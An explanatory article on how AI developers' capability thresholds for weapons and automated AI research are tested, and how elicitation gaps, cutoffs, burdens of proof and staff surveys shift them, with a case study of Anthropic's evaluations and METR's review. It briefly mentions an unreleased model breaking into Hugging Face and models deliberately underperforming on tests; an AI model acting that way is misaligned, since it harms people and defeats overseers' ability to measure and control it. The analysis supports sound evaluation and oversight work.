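# How AI capability thresholds shift when the tests change and the written text does not

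## What is a capability threshold, and how do tests decide whether a model has crossed it?

A capability threshold is a written description of an ability that calls for stronger safeguards once an AI model has it. The companies that build the most advanced models publish these thresholds in safety policies, along with the precautions they intend to take when a model crosses one. For example, a model crosses a typical threshold when it could seriously help someone with little training make a biological or chemical weapon of a kind that already exists. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a survey by a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, lists twelve developers with such policies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon.

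The policies began as voluntary promises, and Anthropic released its first version in September 2023. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, describes them as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act.

### Why developers tie safeguards to abilities

Strong safeguards are expensive, and a model that cannot do much harm does not need them. For example, OpenAI made a new kind of monitoring mandatory for its most capable training runs after one of its unreleased models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing bill, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). A developer that paid this for every model would waste most of the money, but waiting for visible harm would mean adding the safeguards too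 late. A capability threshold therefore requires them when a model acquires the dangerous ability.

The promise takes the form "if the model can do X, we will do Y". People can agree on what should happen at that point without agreeing on when the model will reach it. The developer also makes the promise before it has a finished product and a launch date to protect. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic describes its earlier policy as a successful "forcing function", meaning a deadline that got safety work staffed and funded despite competing commercial priorities. An outsider can also, at least in principle, hold the company to its promise.

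Anthropic originally committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next level, as GovAI recounts. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still publicly committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote the policy to separate what it plans to do itself from what it recommends for the whole industry, and it does not promise to follow the industry recommendations if other developers don't. It argues that if one developer pauses and the others carry on, the least careful developers set the pace. Crossing a threshold therefore commits Anthropic to less than it once did, though the thresholds still shape its safeguards and its public account of risk.

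### One threshold from wording to safeguards

The weapons threshold in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) is the easiest to follow, because OpenAI publishes the most about the steps between the written threshold and the decision about whether a model has crossed it. OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework, but it was still classifying models under the 2025 version on 1 September.

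OpenAI has two levels, High and Critical. A model reaches High in biology and chemistry if it gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" that "enables them to create known biological or chemical threats". A novice is anyone with a basic relevant technical background. OpenAI counts help as counterfactual if it goes beyond what the person could have done with unlimited access to the tools of 2021, the year before ChatGPT appeared. This difference is usually called uplift, which means how much better people do at a harmful task with the model than with a stated alternative.

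The wording is based on a threat model, an account of who would cause the harm and how. At this level, OpenAI is concerned that terrorist attacks by non-state groups using known agents would become more likely and more frequent. OpenAI defines severe harm as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The threat model determines which abilities are worth testing. For example, if novices fail mostly because their laboratory work goes wrong, a model that can diagnose a failed procedure is more worrying than one that can recall textbook facts.

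Developers use proxy tests, measurable tasks that stand in for the dangerous one, because they can't responsibly watch a novice try to build a weapon. OpenAI's domain experts wrote questions that cover five stages, from the first idea to release, and include troubleshooting laboratory work. Other tests check whether the model can operate relevant tools by itself. The threshold covers both chemical and biological threats, but OpenAI prioritizes biological tests and uses them as the indicator for both, because it considers biological weapons capable of more damage. A model that was more capable in chemistry than in biology might therefore not stand out on the main indicators.

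Most of these tests are automated, and they are run on every model the framework covers before release. OpenAI can add slower work it calls deep dives, such as manual probing by experts, studies in real laboratories, and assessments by outside evaluators.

A model's score depends on how hard testers work to bring out its full ability, a process called elicitation that can involve prompts, tools, extra training and computing budget. OpenAI aims to elicit as much ability as the adversary in its threat model could. Its testers use the most capable settings, a version of the model that almost never refuses, and the best available scaffolds (software that lets a model use tools and work through many steps). OpenAI treats each round's result as a lower bound because people may find better techniques later. OpenAI's framework sets no minimum for the hours or money that testers must spend.

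The next step is to set a cutoff, the score at which a result counts as a warning or as a crossing. OpenAI sets cutoffs for its automated tests in advance and calls them "indicative thresholds," but its framework does not include the numbers. The results go into a Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group, an internal panel of company leaders. If the scores stay below the cutoffs, the group may conclude that the model lacks the capability and recommend no further action. If the scores go above them, the group can declare the threshold crossed or ask for a deep dive, so a high score usually leaves room for argument. Because a low score can end the inquiry, the position of the cutoff matters more than the word "indicative" suggests.

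OpenAI also relies on expert judgement. It bases its finding on all the available evidence, including how sound the tests were, so the group can discount a result it distrusts. A recent example comes from the cybersecurity part of the framework. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, reported that after a few days of tests on its model Astra, together with expert assessments, the company could not rule out the Critical level. By 1 September OpenAI had run more tests, and in *Path to Astra* it judged that the model met that level.

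The Safety Advisory Group only makes recommendations. OpenAI's chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, makes the final decision, can act without the group, and appoints its members. A board committee can review decisions, and the full board can reverse them.

If a model is rated High, OpenAI must tighten security around it and put safeguards against misuse in place before outside release. The safeguards might include training the model to refuse harmful requests, monitoring its use, or restricting access to trusted customers. How good they must be is a separate judgement. One critic, in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, approved of the general direction but found it "very unclear what level of assurance would suffice". At the Critical level, the stated requirement is that OpenAI halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards.

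### Three wordings, three sets of decision-makers

Anthropic's nearest equivalent covers models able to "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" make or obtain, and then deploy, chemical or biological weapons "with serious potential for catastrophic damages". Anthropic gives an undergraduate science degree as its example of a basic background. In Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), a model reaches the matching level when it gives "low to medium resourced actors uplift in reference scenarios", resulting in "additional expected harm at severe scale". This level also covers radiological and nuclear threats.

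These thresholds sound alike but require different evidence. Anthropic and OpenAI describe help that a person receives. Google describes a change in expected harm, so its assessors also need to estimate how many people would attempt an attack and how many of those would succeed. Google measures uplift against a world without generative AI, and OpenAI measures it against the tools of 2021. Anthropic states no baseline for this threshold, though its separate threshold on novel weapons uses a baseline of a world with only the best AI models of 2023. With the same test results, a model could plausibly cross one of these thresholds and not another.

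| Step | Anthropic, version 3.4, July 2026 | OpenAI, version 2, April 2025 | Google DeepMind, version 3.1, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written threshold | Fixed | Fixed | Fixed |
| Baseline for uplift | None stated | Tools of 2021 | No generative AI |
| Proxy tests | Open | Types described, choice open | Purpose described, choice open |
| Elicitation | Open | Aim described, effort open | "Appropriate" tools and computing, effort open |
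| Cutoff | None given | Chosen in advance, numbers not in the text | Alert thresholds, numbers not in the text |
| Final decision | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Chief executive or designate | An unnamed "appropriate governance function" |
| Safeguards | Existing protections or stronger | Set standard for security and misuse | Recommended security level, other measures case by case |

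The public texts are least specific about the middle of the chain, where the evidence comes from. Anthropic is the most open about this. It writes that it cannot give "highly specific advance detail" on which evaluations will decide whether a model has passed a threshold, and it asks for a strong argument for safety instead of a fixed list of tests. It also concedes that developers may therefore have very different ideas of a good risk assessment. Some of its thresholds are more exact than the one for weapons. For example, the threshold for automated AI research contains numbers.

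At Anthropic, the chief executive shares the decision with the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy. The officer also decides how to interpret the policy, which matters for a phrase like "significantly help". The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the board, normally learn of the decision afterwards. They must approve it when the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models pose similar dangers anyway.

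Google's text is the least clear about who decides. An "appropriate governance function" decides whether the risk that remains after safeguards is acceptable, but the framework does not identify its members. It also does not name a person or body to decide the earlier question of whether a model has reached the critical level. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review published on Substack, welcomed the update overall but called the governance section thin and criticised its reliance on internal judgement.

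Anthropic already applies its ASL-3 protections, the third tier of its safeguards, which include security controls and filters on dangerous requests. It plans to maintain or improve them. A new finding that a model has crossed the company's weapons threshold would therefore change less than a similar finding for a developer or threshold that does not yet have safeguards in place.

Because the policies don't specify the tests, readers mostly learn which ones counted afterwards, usually from the system card, a report that a developer publishes with a model and that includes its safety test results. Since February 2026 Anthropic's policy has also required risk reports, which assess catastrophic risk across all its publicly deployed models and some internal ones. Anthropic publishes these every three to six months, whether or not it is launching a model, and states in them whether it believes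 it has crossed its thresholds. Google publishes comparable documents. The part on weapons in its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) covers threat modelling, an assessment against the critical level, outside testing, and the possibility that the model recognised the tests and deliberately underperformed.

### The warning cutoff and the threshold

A test score is only evidence about whether a model has crossed a capability threshold. Suppose a developer has an automated test of laboratory troubleshooting and sets the cutoff at 60%. A score of 65% does not show that a novice could use the model to make a weapon, because the novice might still fail at a stage the test leaves out. But the developer has lost a reason to be confident that the model is below the threshold, and now has to investigate further. A score of 55% is reassuring only if the test tracks the real danger and the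 testers got the model's best work out of it.

Developers have good reason to set the cutoff below the point of real danger, because models improve between tests. Google designs its "alert thresholds" to go off when a model may reach the critical level before the next full assessment. OpenAI's indicative thresholds instead mark scores at which a model may already have reached a capability threshold. Anthropic once required a sixfold safety buffer between its models and a threshold, but it dropped the figure in October 2024 because it judged the science of testing too immature to determine how large the buffer should be.

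Successive models can fall between the alert threshold and the critical level. Google reported that Gemini 3.1 Pro, like Gemini 3 Pro before it, had reached the alert threshold for cyberattacks but not the uplift that the critical level requires. This comes from the model card (a short system card) for Gemini 3.1 Pro, as reproduced on ConductAtlas, a site that republishes company documents.

Google has also added "tracked capability levels", which are separate thresholds, not warning scores. In an April 2026 addition to *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework*, Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) explain that these levels should help the company spot less extreme risks sooner. The weapons level has its own wording, which describes attacks that would do significant but not severe harm, and reaching it calls for lighter precautions.

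Google can change an alert threshold without changing the wording of the critical level. It may adjust the threshold if progress is so fast that the buffer looks too small. It may also update the threshold after a model reaches it, if Google's assessors find that the risk remains acceptable and the model is still far from the critical level.

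## How can a threshold move when its wording stays the same?

A written threshold describes an ability, but the developer sees only test scores. The policy text usually leaves open several choices that affect how capable a model has to be before the developer acts. Simple arithmetic shows how much each choice matters.

Imagine a scale from 0 to 100 for a dangerous ability, such as helping a novice make a weapon, and suppose that the wording of the threshold corresponds to 60. No developer has such a scale, but pretending that one exists makes the effects easier to see. A model's test score is then:

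score = real ability − elicitation gap + noise

The elicitation gap is the difference between how the model does on the test and how it could do with better elicitation. Noise is variation in the score due to luck, such as which questions happened to be on the test. The developer declares the threshold met when the score passes the cutoff, and the effective threshold is the model's real ability at that point.

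If we ignore noise for now, the effective threshold is the cutoff plus the gap, which is the amount of ability the testers miss. Suppose the written threshold is 60, the cutoff is 50 and the gap is 10. A model with a real ability of 60 scores 50, so the effective threshold is also 60. The cutoff has to be ten points below the written threshold to make up for the gap.

Now suppose the gap widens to 20, perhaps because the testers had a week instead of a month. A model with an ability of 60 scores only 40, so nobody notices that it has reached the line. The effective threshold has moved to 70, although the developer has not changed its policy or its cutoff.

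Nobody knows how wide the gap is. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, argue that tests can show that a model has at least a certain ability but can't show that it has no more, because there is no principled way to tell whether testers have brought out its full ability. One of their examples is a model that exploited 5% of a set of software flaws, then 71% after other researchers built better tools around it. A developer that puts its cutoff at 50 is therefore guessing that the gap is about 10. METR found that developers' policies commonly state an intention not to underestimate a model's full capabilities, but this doesn't show how close testers came to measuring them. *Frontier Lag* (2026) makes the same point about academic research, arguing that a claim about a model's capabilities, without an account of the elicitation,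 is really a claim about a testing configuration.

One response is to leave room for error. A developer that believes the gap is 10 but worries that it might be 20 could lower its cutoff to 40. The effective threshold would then be between 50 and 60, depending on the true gap. The EU's 2025 *Code of Practice for GPAI* (general-purpose AI) requires an "appropriate" safety margin that accounts for weak elicitation and other uncertainties, but it gives no number. According to the European Commission, the Code's safety chapter is relevant only to the few companies that provide the most advanced models.

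### How sure does the developer have to be?

Noise matters most when a score lands near the cutoff. Suppose the gap is 10 again and the test has a standard error of 5, so about two-thirds of a model's scores fall within five points of its long-run average. A model with an ability of 60 then averages 50 but passes the cutoff only half the time. When scores are noisy, the effective threshold is best understood as the ability at which a model has an even chance of triggering a declaration.

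If the developer compares the score directly with the cutoff, the effective threshold is still 60. Suppose instead that it declares a crossing only when it has 95% confidence that the model's average score is above the cutoff. This requirement is one-sided because it guards only against declaring a crossing that hasn't happened. The score has to beat the cutoff by 1.64 standard errors, or about 8 points, so the model needs a score of 58 and the effective threshold rises to about 68.

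The developer could instead reverse the burden of proof and declare a crossing unless it has 95% confidence that the average score is below the cutoff. Any score above about 42 then counts as a crossing, and the effective threshold falls to about 52. The two rules put the threshold 16 points apart, even though the wording, test and cutoff are the same.

Metrologists have long dealt with this problem. JCGM 106, a 2012 guide published by the OIML, the international organisation for legal metrology, explains how to decide whether something meets a limit when measurements are uncertain. In one of its examples, police want to be 99.9% sure that a driver has broken a limit of 100 km/h before they issue a ticket, and their radar has an uncertainty of 2%. They should therefore ticket only drivers measured at about 107 km/h or more. The legal limit is still 100, but a driver measured at 105 is not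 fined. The opposite rule applies to a factory that has to prove its products are within a limit, so it needs readings comfortably inside that limit.

Both rules lead to mistakes. Suppose a model has an ability of 65, five points past the written line. If the developer demands proof of a crossing, the model triggers the threshold only about a quarter of the time. If the developer demands proof that there is no crossing, it triggers the threshold more than 99% of the time, but a model with an ability of 52, eight points below the line, also triggers it half the time. The OIML guide warns that, for a given measuring system, reducing one kind of mistake increases the other. *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (2026), a theoretical paper on how companies respond to regulators' tests, likewise notes that a regulator who chooses the rate of false alarms also determines how often the test catches real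 violations.

The burden of proof also determines whether a cheaper, less precise test favours the developer. If the developer uses a quarter as many questions, the standard error doubles to 10. The effective threshold then rises to about 76 if the developer needs proof that the threshold was crossed, and falls to about 44 if the developer needs proof that it was not.

In the extreme case, a test is too uninformative to clear any model. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) states that current tests are in general "not yet sufficient to rule out a given harmful capability". A developer that took this literally and insisted on ruling the capability out would have to treat every reasonably capable model as over the threshold. Treating a model this way without finding that it has the capability is called a precautionary designation.

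Outsiders often can't tell which burden of proof applies. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) recommended that OpenAI give more detail on the criteria its Safety Advisory Group uses to reach a decision. Without published criteria, the group could switch burdens of proof without changing the threshold's wording.

### Combining several tests

Developers usually run more than one test, so they also need a way to combine the results. Suppose a developer runs three independent tests, and a model has a 0.6 chance of passing the cutoff on each. (Passing is the worrying outcome, because it means the model showed the ability.) If one pass is enough to trigger the threshold, the chance of triggering it is 1 − 0.4³, or 0.94. If the developer requires two passes, the chance is 0.65, and if it requires all three, the chance is 0.6³, or 0.22.

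The same calculation gives effective thresholds. With a gap of 10 and a standard error of 5 on each test, the effective threshold is about 56 if any one pass is enough, 60 if two are needed and 64 if all three are. A developer that goes from one test to three might therefore have become more or less cautious, and it is impossible to tell which from the number of tests alone.

Real tests are rarely independent. For example, the same clumsy software might hold a model back on all three. This narrows the differences between the rules. If the tests always agreed, the chance of triggering the threshold would be 0.6 under every rule.

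An average also depends on how the developer weights the tests. Suppose a model scores 80, 70 and 30 on three tests. With equal weights, its average is 60. If the last test makes up half of the total and the others a quarter each, the average is 52.5. Both averages are above the cutoff of 50. But if the developer requires proof that the model has crossed the cutoff, and the average has a standard error of 5, the model needs 58 points, and only the equally weighted average is high enough.

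Reasonable experts could disagree about which weighting is right, because the choice depends on what they think stops an attacker. If the low score came from a test of hands-on laboratory work, and that is where most novices fail, it makes sense to give it half the weight. If the test was badly designed, it makes sense to drop it, which raises the average to 75.

### Changing the meaning instead of the measurement

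In all of these examples, the developer was still trying to catch models with an ability of 60, but it became better or worse at doing so. The target itself can also change if staff reinterpret a vague term. Suppose a policy covers models that "significantly help" novices, and staff have been reading this as an ability of 60. They later decide that help is significant only from 70, and they raise the cutoff to 60 to match. The effective threshold is now 70, the same as when the gap widened to 20. But this time the tests catch exactly the models the developer means to catch, so any complaint has to be about what the policy promised.

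*Position* (Wallach, Desai and colleagues, 2025) offers a useful way to separate these disputes. It borrows a distinction from the social sciences between the broad idea people have in mind, an explicit definition of it, the instruments that measure it, and the resulting measurements. For thresholds, the phrase "significantly help" is the broad idea, a statement of how much help counts would be the definition, and the tests, cutoffs and scoring rules are the instruments. A public health expert who has never tested an AI model can have a sound opinion on the definition, but judging the size of the elicitation gap requires expertise in testing.

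Wallach and colleagues point out that when nobody writes the definition down, many of the choices behind it are visible only in the instruments, where most outsiders will struggle to follow them. Suppose an outsider learns that a developer has raised its cutoff from 50 to 60. The staff may have reinterpreted "significantly" or become more tolerant of risk. They may also have closed the elicitation gap, in which case a cutoff of 60 keeps the effective threshold the same.

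Edits to the policy text are easier to find because anyone with both versions can compare them. *Silent Revision* (2026) does this to identify changes to safety frameworks that developers did not disclose. In one example, the earlier text covered a model that "can or has been used to accelerate AI development", while the later text covered only one that "has been used" in this way. The EU Code also requires a changelog for every update to a framework, but a wider elicitation gap would not appear there because it doesn't update the framework.

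The table sorts the possible changes by the part of the process they affect. Each row starts from a cutoff of 50, a gap of 10 and, where noise matters, a standard error of 5.

| What changes | New setting | Ability the developer means to catch | Effective threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Cutoff 50, gap 10 | 60 | 60 |
| Elicitation | Gap widens to 20 | 60 | 70 |
| Cutoff | Lowered to 40 | 60 | 50 |
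| Choice of test | Test 15 points harder, same cutoff | 60 | 75 |
| Burden of proof | 95% confidence needed to declare a crossing | 60 | 68 |
| Burden of proof | 95% confidence needed to avoid declaring one | 60 | 52 |
| Combining tests | Any one of three suffices | 60 | 56 |
| Combining tests | All three needed | 60 | 64 |
| Meaning of a term | "Significantly" reread, cutoff raised to 60 | 70 | 70 |

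Changes can also add up or cancel out. A gap of 20 combined with a demand for proof of a crossing puts the effective threshold at 78, while the same gap combined with a cutoff of 40 leaves it at 60. You therefore can't tell which way the threshold has moved overall from one change alone.

### What the arithmetic leaves out

The biggest simplification is treating ability as one number. A model that scores 80, 70 and 30 on three tests has the same average as one that scores 60 on all of them, but they are not equally dangerous. The first model may be nearly useless to an attacker who needs help at every stage, yet it may be the more dangerous of the two if the attacker is already competent at the stage where it scores 30. Strictly speaking, a policy has many effective thresholds, one for each mixture of strengths and weaknesses.

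Tests also differ in what they measure, and some measure the wrong thing. In *Declare and Justify*, a proposal for regulating AI testing, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) note that a low score on a proxy test is reassuring only if a model must be able to do the proxy task to do the dangerous one. If a model can cause the same harm another way, it can fail the test and still be dangerous. Changing the cutoff would not fix this. Under their proposal, regulators would require developers to publish and justify such assumptions, including the assumption that elicitation was adequate, and outside experts would review them.

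The gap can also differ from test to test and from model to model, and it depends on who might misuse the model. A gap that matters for a well-funded government laboratory may not matter for an amateur, who couldn't draw out the extra ability. The people who make the final decision don't apply a formula, and they can discount a result they distrust. In effect, they can adjust each test's cutoff after seeing the score.

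For these reasons, nobody can calculate the effective threshold of a real policy to the nearest point. I would trust the arithmetic to show the direction of a change and roughly which changes are large compared with the noise.

### How thresholds drift without anyone deciding to move them

A shift is intended if someone at the company means to make the threshold easier or harder to trigger, and unintended if it is a side effect of something else. An intended shift isn't necessarily dishonest. For example, Google's policy openly allows the company to adjust its alert thresholds. An unintended shift can be just as large, and the people responsible may not know it has happened.

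A common cause is saturation, which happens when models score so high on a test that it can no longer show that they lack the ability. If the developer keeps the test and still treats a high score as a crossing, models well below the written line will trigger the threshold. If it switches to a test on which the same model scores 15 points lower and keeps the cutoff of 50, the effective threshold rises from 60 to 75. Keeping the threshold at 60 would require lowering the cutoff to 35. Without some way of comparing the two tests, the developer can't work this out and could raise the threshold substantially by accident.

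A threshold can also drift when the developer changes nothing. Suppose the testers use the same prompts and tools for a year, while people outside the company find better ones. The gap between what a skilled user can get the model to do and what the test measures then widens, so the effective threshold rises. It can also fall. If test questions leak into the training data and add five points to a model's score without making it more capable, the effective threshold drops from 60 to 55.

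Cost and deadlines mostly affect test quality. Studies with human participants are slow and expensive, so a developer in a hurry may run a smaller study or rely on automated questions. Developers can also easily postpone building a test for an ability that no model has yet.

Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities*, model what happens when tests are weak or missing at higher levels of danger. They place danger on a single scale and give each part of the scale a sensitivity, which is how readily the tests there detect a model that has reached that level. The developer's estimate is the highest level that any test has detected. This estimate can be too low but not too high, because the calculation assumes no false alarms. As models advance from the threshold to the top of the scale, the chance that the tests never detect the crossing is e^(−S),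 where S is the sensitivity added up over that range.

In one model, the threshold was 5 on a scale of 10, and danger rose by one point per time step. With weak but steady tests, the developer noticed the crossing 1.5 steps late on average, when danger had reached about 6.5. With tests four times as sensitive, the delay fell to 0.5 steps, so the developer noticed at about 5.5, although the written threshold was still 5.

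The weak tests eventually caught most crossings and missed just under 10%. But when Bova and colleagues sharply cut the tests' sensitivity above level 6, to simulate evaluators running out of resources for harder tests, the chance of missing the crossing rose to 40%. When they also moved the threshold up into the poorly tested region, that chance exceeded 80%, even for the developer with better tests at lower levels. Good test coverage below a threshold therefore doesn't help much if there is little coverage above it.

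Bova and colleagues also simulated competition between developers, assuming that spending on new tests falls as commercial pressure grows. Early tests kept the estimates accurate for a while, but the estimates fell far behind just past the threshold. This pattern is worrying because a good record up to that point would lead people to trust the tests. However, the result follows largely from the assumption about spending, and the researchers acknowledge that their strong assumptions are unlikely to hold in practice. The simulation shows one way testing could fail and is not evidence that any particular developer's testing has failed this way.

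### Which way the incentives push

Safeguards cost money and can delay a launch, so a developer often benefits when a model stays below the threshold. This incentive can shift the effective threshold even if everyone involved is honest. Suppose the staff accept a low score but repeat the test after a high one, and declare a crossing only if both scores are above the cutoff. A model with an ability of 60 has an even chance of scoring above the cutoff on each test, so it now triggers the threshold a quarter of the time instead of half. The effective threshold rises from 60 to about 63. Rechecking a surprising result is good practice, but rechecking only the unwelcome ones causes this shift. If the staff always ran the test twice and averaged the scores, the effective threshold would return to 60.

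OpenAI's procedure, in which a low score can end the inquiry, is lopsided in a similar way. The similarity is limited because OpenAI's follow-up work can be more informative than the original test and could confirm a crossing as easily as overturn it. Bova and colleagues describe a worse version, which they call motivated reasoning. Staff dismiss an early warning as a false alarm, often as a deadline approaches, and then put their remaining effort into justifying the dismissal. New tests they design for this purpose can distort the estimate further.

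*Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) asked 166 experts how strongly they agreed with 98 statements, on a scale from −2 to 2. The statement that conflicts of interest can influence how thresholds are set averaged 1.54, the second-highest score in the survey. Respondents also agreed that companies may downplay risks, perhaps unintentionally, to stay within limits on acceptable risk (1.44). People in the private sector agreed much less (0.67) than everyone else (1.46) that the limitations of current tests make capability thresholds hard to set and evaluate. The survey collected opinions about what could happen and did not examine what companies had done.

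Developers don't always benefit from a higher threshold. Ruling out an ability can take months of expensive work, so a developer that already has the required safeguards may find it cheaper to declare the threshold met. It might also like to be seen as cautious, or to imply that its model is powerful. Anthropic is in roughly this position with its weapons threshold, since its ASL-3 protections are already in place.

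## What happens when the tests are replaced or reweighted?

Once a test is saturated, the developer has to find other evidence or declare the threshold met. Anthropic had to find other evidence for its threshold on automated AI research several times between late 2025 and September 2026. Its published documents give enough detail to compare each replacement with the earlier evidence.

Anthropic also rewrote this threshold, so the tests explain only part of the change. The older version, AI R&D-4, covered a model that could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at the company. By September 2026, the threshold covered either a model that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or a dramatic speedup in AI progress that was probably due at least partly to automated research.

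### From timed tasks to staff opinion

Anthropic's earlier policy set a checkpoint before the threshold, which a model would reach when it could do a wide range of software tasks that take an expert two to eight hours. Such tasks are convenient tests because programmers can estimate how long each one takes and a computer can check the answer. One source was SWE-bench Verified, a public collection of real software problems that human engineers have confirmed are solvable. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in February, still reported that Claude Opus 4.6 solved an average of about 21 of 45 harder problems from this collection.

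A researcher's job involves more than a day of well-defined programming, so Anthropic also built two suites of research tasks. In the first, models speed up machine-learning code, train small models and, in one task, write a compiler for an unusual programming language. The second contains scaled-down versions of projects that Anthropic's researchers have worked on.

In its November 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic reported that the model passed about 69% of the harder compiler tests, short of the 90% cutoff, which Anthropic estimated to represent 40 hours of human effort. On the second suite, Opus 4.5 scored 0.604, a weighted average of its task scores. Anthropic had set the cutoff at 0.6, below which a score would rule out AI R&D-4 and above which it would call for closer scrutiny.

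The second suite was now saturated in the sense that its scores could no longer rule out that a model had reached the threshold, so they gave Anthropic no reason to stop investigating. The scores could still rise and help rank models.

The margin was only 0.004, so the choice of weights matters. Anthropic based them on the quality of each task and how well it covered important research skills, and people could reasonably disagree about both. If one task carried 10% of the weight and the model scored 0.9 on it, the other tasks would average about 0.571. Cutting that task's weight to 8.7% would then bring the total just below 0.6, low enough to rule the threshold out. Anthropic reported the higher score, so there is no sign that it adjusted the weights to avoid a crossing, but a small and defensible change could have avoided one.

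The same system card introduced a staff survey, which Anthropic described as a new evaluation. Eighteen employees, mostly recruited from the 30 heaviest users of its coding tool, spent more than two hours trying the model on their own research. Anthropic would rule out that the model had reached the threshold if fewer than half of the participants thought it could completely automate a junior researcher and their median estimate of its productivity boost was below threefold.

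None of the 18 people surveyed thought the model had crossed the threshold, although two called it a near-complete replacement for an entry-level researcher, with caveats. The median estimate was a 100% improvement. Anthropic used a survey because it thought building a representative set of research tasks might cost more and work less well than measuring how AI affected its own research.

### The survey on Claude Opus 4.6

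By February 2026 the task suites were of little further use. Claude Opus 4.6 scored at or near the maximum on most of the first suite and 0.613 on the second. *When the evaluator becomes the evaluated*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, reports that an experimental setup produced a 427-fold speedup on a task in which the model makes code run faster. The task's cutoff was 100-fold, and Anthropic associated a 300-fold speedup with about 40 hours of expert work.

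Anthropic therefore relied mainly on another staff survey, in which it asked 16 technical employees whether the model could become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months, given better scaffolding and tools. It reported that none believed the model met the threshold. They thought it couldn't manage week-long, ambiguous tasks by itself and lacked the organisational knowledge to set priorities.

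This survey differed from the one on Opus 4.5 in its respondents and its question, as well as in the model. Anthropic included people from general research channels and infrastructure roles to make the group more representative. The question now allowed for three months of improvements, which made the threshold easier to meet. Anthropic described the new productivity estimates as more modest than those from its earlier surveys of heavy users, but the median was again 100%. Because the respondents had changed, it is hard to know whether the new model was no more useful or the new respondents got less out of it.

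In *Claude Opus 4.6*, the commentator thezvi objected that Anthropic could no longer use its methods to rule out that the model had reached the threshold, and "went forward anyway" based on a survey of employees. Thezvi still accepted that the model could be released under the existing safeguards, and considered every other developer's system worse.

### What METR found in the survey

In May 2026 METR published *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, which reports that Anthropic gave METR the survey questions and summaries of its conversations with respondents. The lowest answer available on the main question was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". Someone who thought the chance was 45% would have had to choose the same answer as someone who thought it was zero.

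Five of the 16 respondents initially gave a different answer. Anthropic contacted them and wrote in the model's system card that they had either been forecasting an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic on reflection. One of the five never directly answered the question, and METR objected that Anthropic had counted this missing response as a negative. It would have been more accurate to say that 15 people put the chance below 50% after follow-up and one did not directly answer. METR expected Anthropic to correct this and prepared an updated review that took the correction into account.

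METR was also concerned that Anthropic had followed up only with people whose answers implied higher risk. An employee may feel more pressure to give a reassuring answer in a conversation than on a form. METR had no reason to think that the pressure was strong in this case, but it had seen only summaries. Rechecking only the unwelcome answers also raises the effective threshold, even when everyone is honest.

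The survey's framing could have pushed the answers in the same direction. Its title mentioned ASL-4, the tier of safeguards at stake, and its opening described it as a main input on ruling that tier "out or in". The key question appeared in a table about abilities that "we don't expect to see" within three months. METR considered these minor problems and was more concerned that people are poor judges of how AI affects their own work, which it had learned from randomised trials with software developers. It thought they would be especially unreliable at estimating the best performance anyone could get from a model they had barely used.

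### How much can sixteen people show?

Suppose Anthropic had picked the 16 people at random and all had answered "no" without any follow-up. If a share p of all such staff would answer "yes", the chance of 16 negative answers is (1 − p)¹⁶. This falls to 5% when p is about 17%, so the survey would be compatible, at the usual 95% confidence level, with up to about one in six of these employees believing that the model met the threshold. With 15 direct answers, the upper limit is about 18%. Anthropic would have needed 59 negative answers to bring the limit below 5%.

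The first round of answers allows for far more disagreement. Five out of 16 is 31%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 11% to 59%. Both calculations estimate the share of employees who would answer a certain way, not how likely the model was to meet the threshold. The employees could all be wrong in the same direction.

The follow-ups probably affected how the result looked more than they affected the decision. With a rule like the one it used for Opus 4.5, Anthropic could have published the original answers and still ruled out the threshold, because five positive answers out of 16 is fewer than half and the median productivity boost was below threefold. The Opus 4.5 rule doesn't carry over exactly, since the questions were different. The risk report gives no number of positive answers that would have counted as a crossing.

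METR agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research was very low, but it found the report's evidence inadequate to show this. METR relied on its own tests of the model and on the lack of credible reports, after months of public use, that the model had substantially automated any dangerous field of research. Some of this evidence did not exist when Anthropic released the model. Anthropic seems to have been right, but a developer deciding whether a new model is safe to release won't have evidence from months of public use.

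METR also thought the survey's question, whether the model could replace an employee, was too narrow. A model could do all the engineering, experiments and analysis while people still chose the direction of research. This would not be full automation, but it could greatly speed up AI progress and create the same dangers. A better survey on the same question would not fix this gap.

### After the task suites

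Claude Mythos Preview, which followed in April 2026, exceeded what the first suite could measure. According to *Section 2*, hugobowne's summary of the model's system card, the model beat the best human performance on every automated research task. It made language-model training code run 52 times faster, compared with 34 times for Opus 4.6 and 17 for Opus 4.5.

A suite can count as saturated while models still have room to improve on one of its tasks. On the compiler task, Mythos Preview passed 77.2% of the tests, up from 65.8% for Opus 4.6 but below Anthropic's November cutoff of 90%. In September, Anthropic wrote more cautiously that recent models had passed the highest human baselines on "many" of these tasks.

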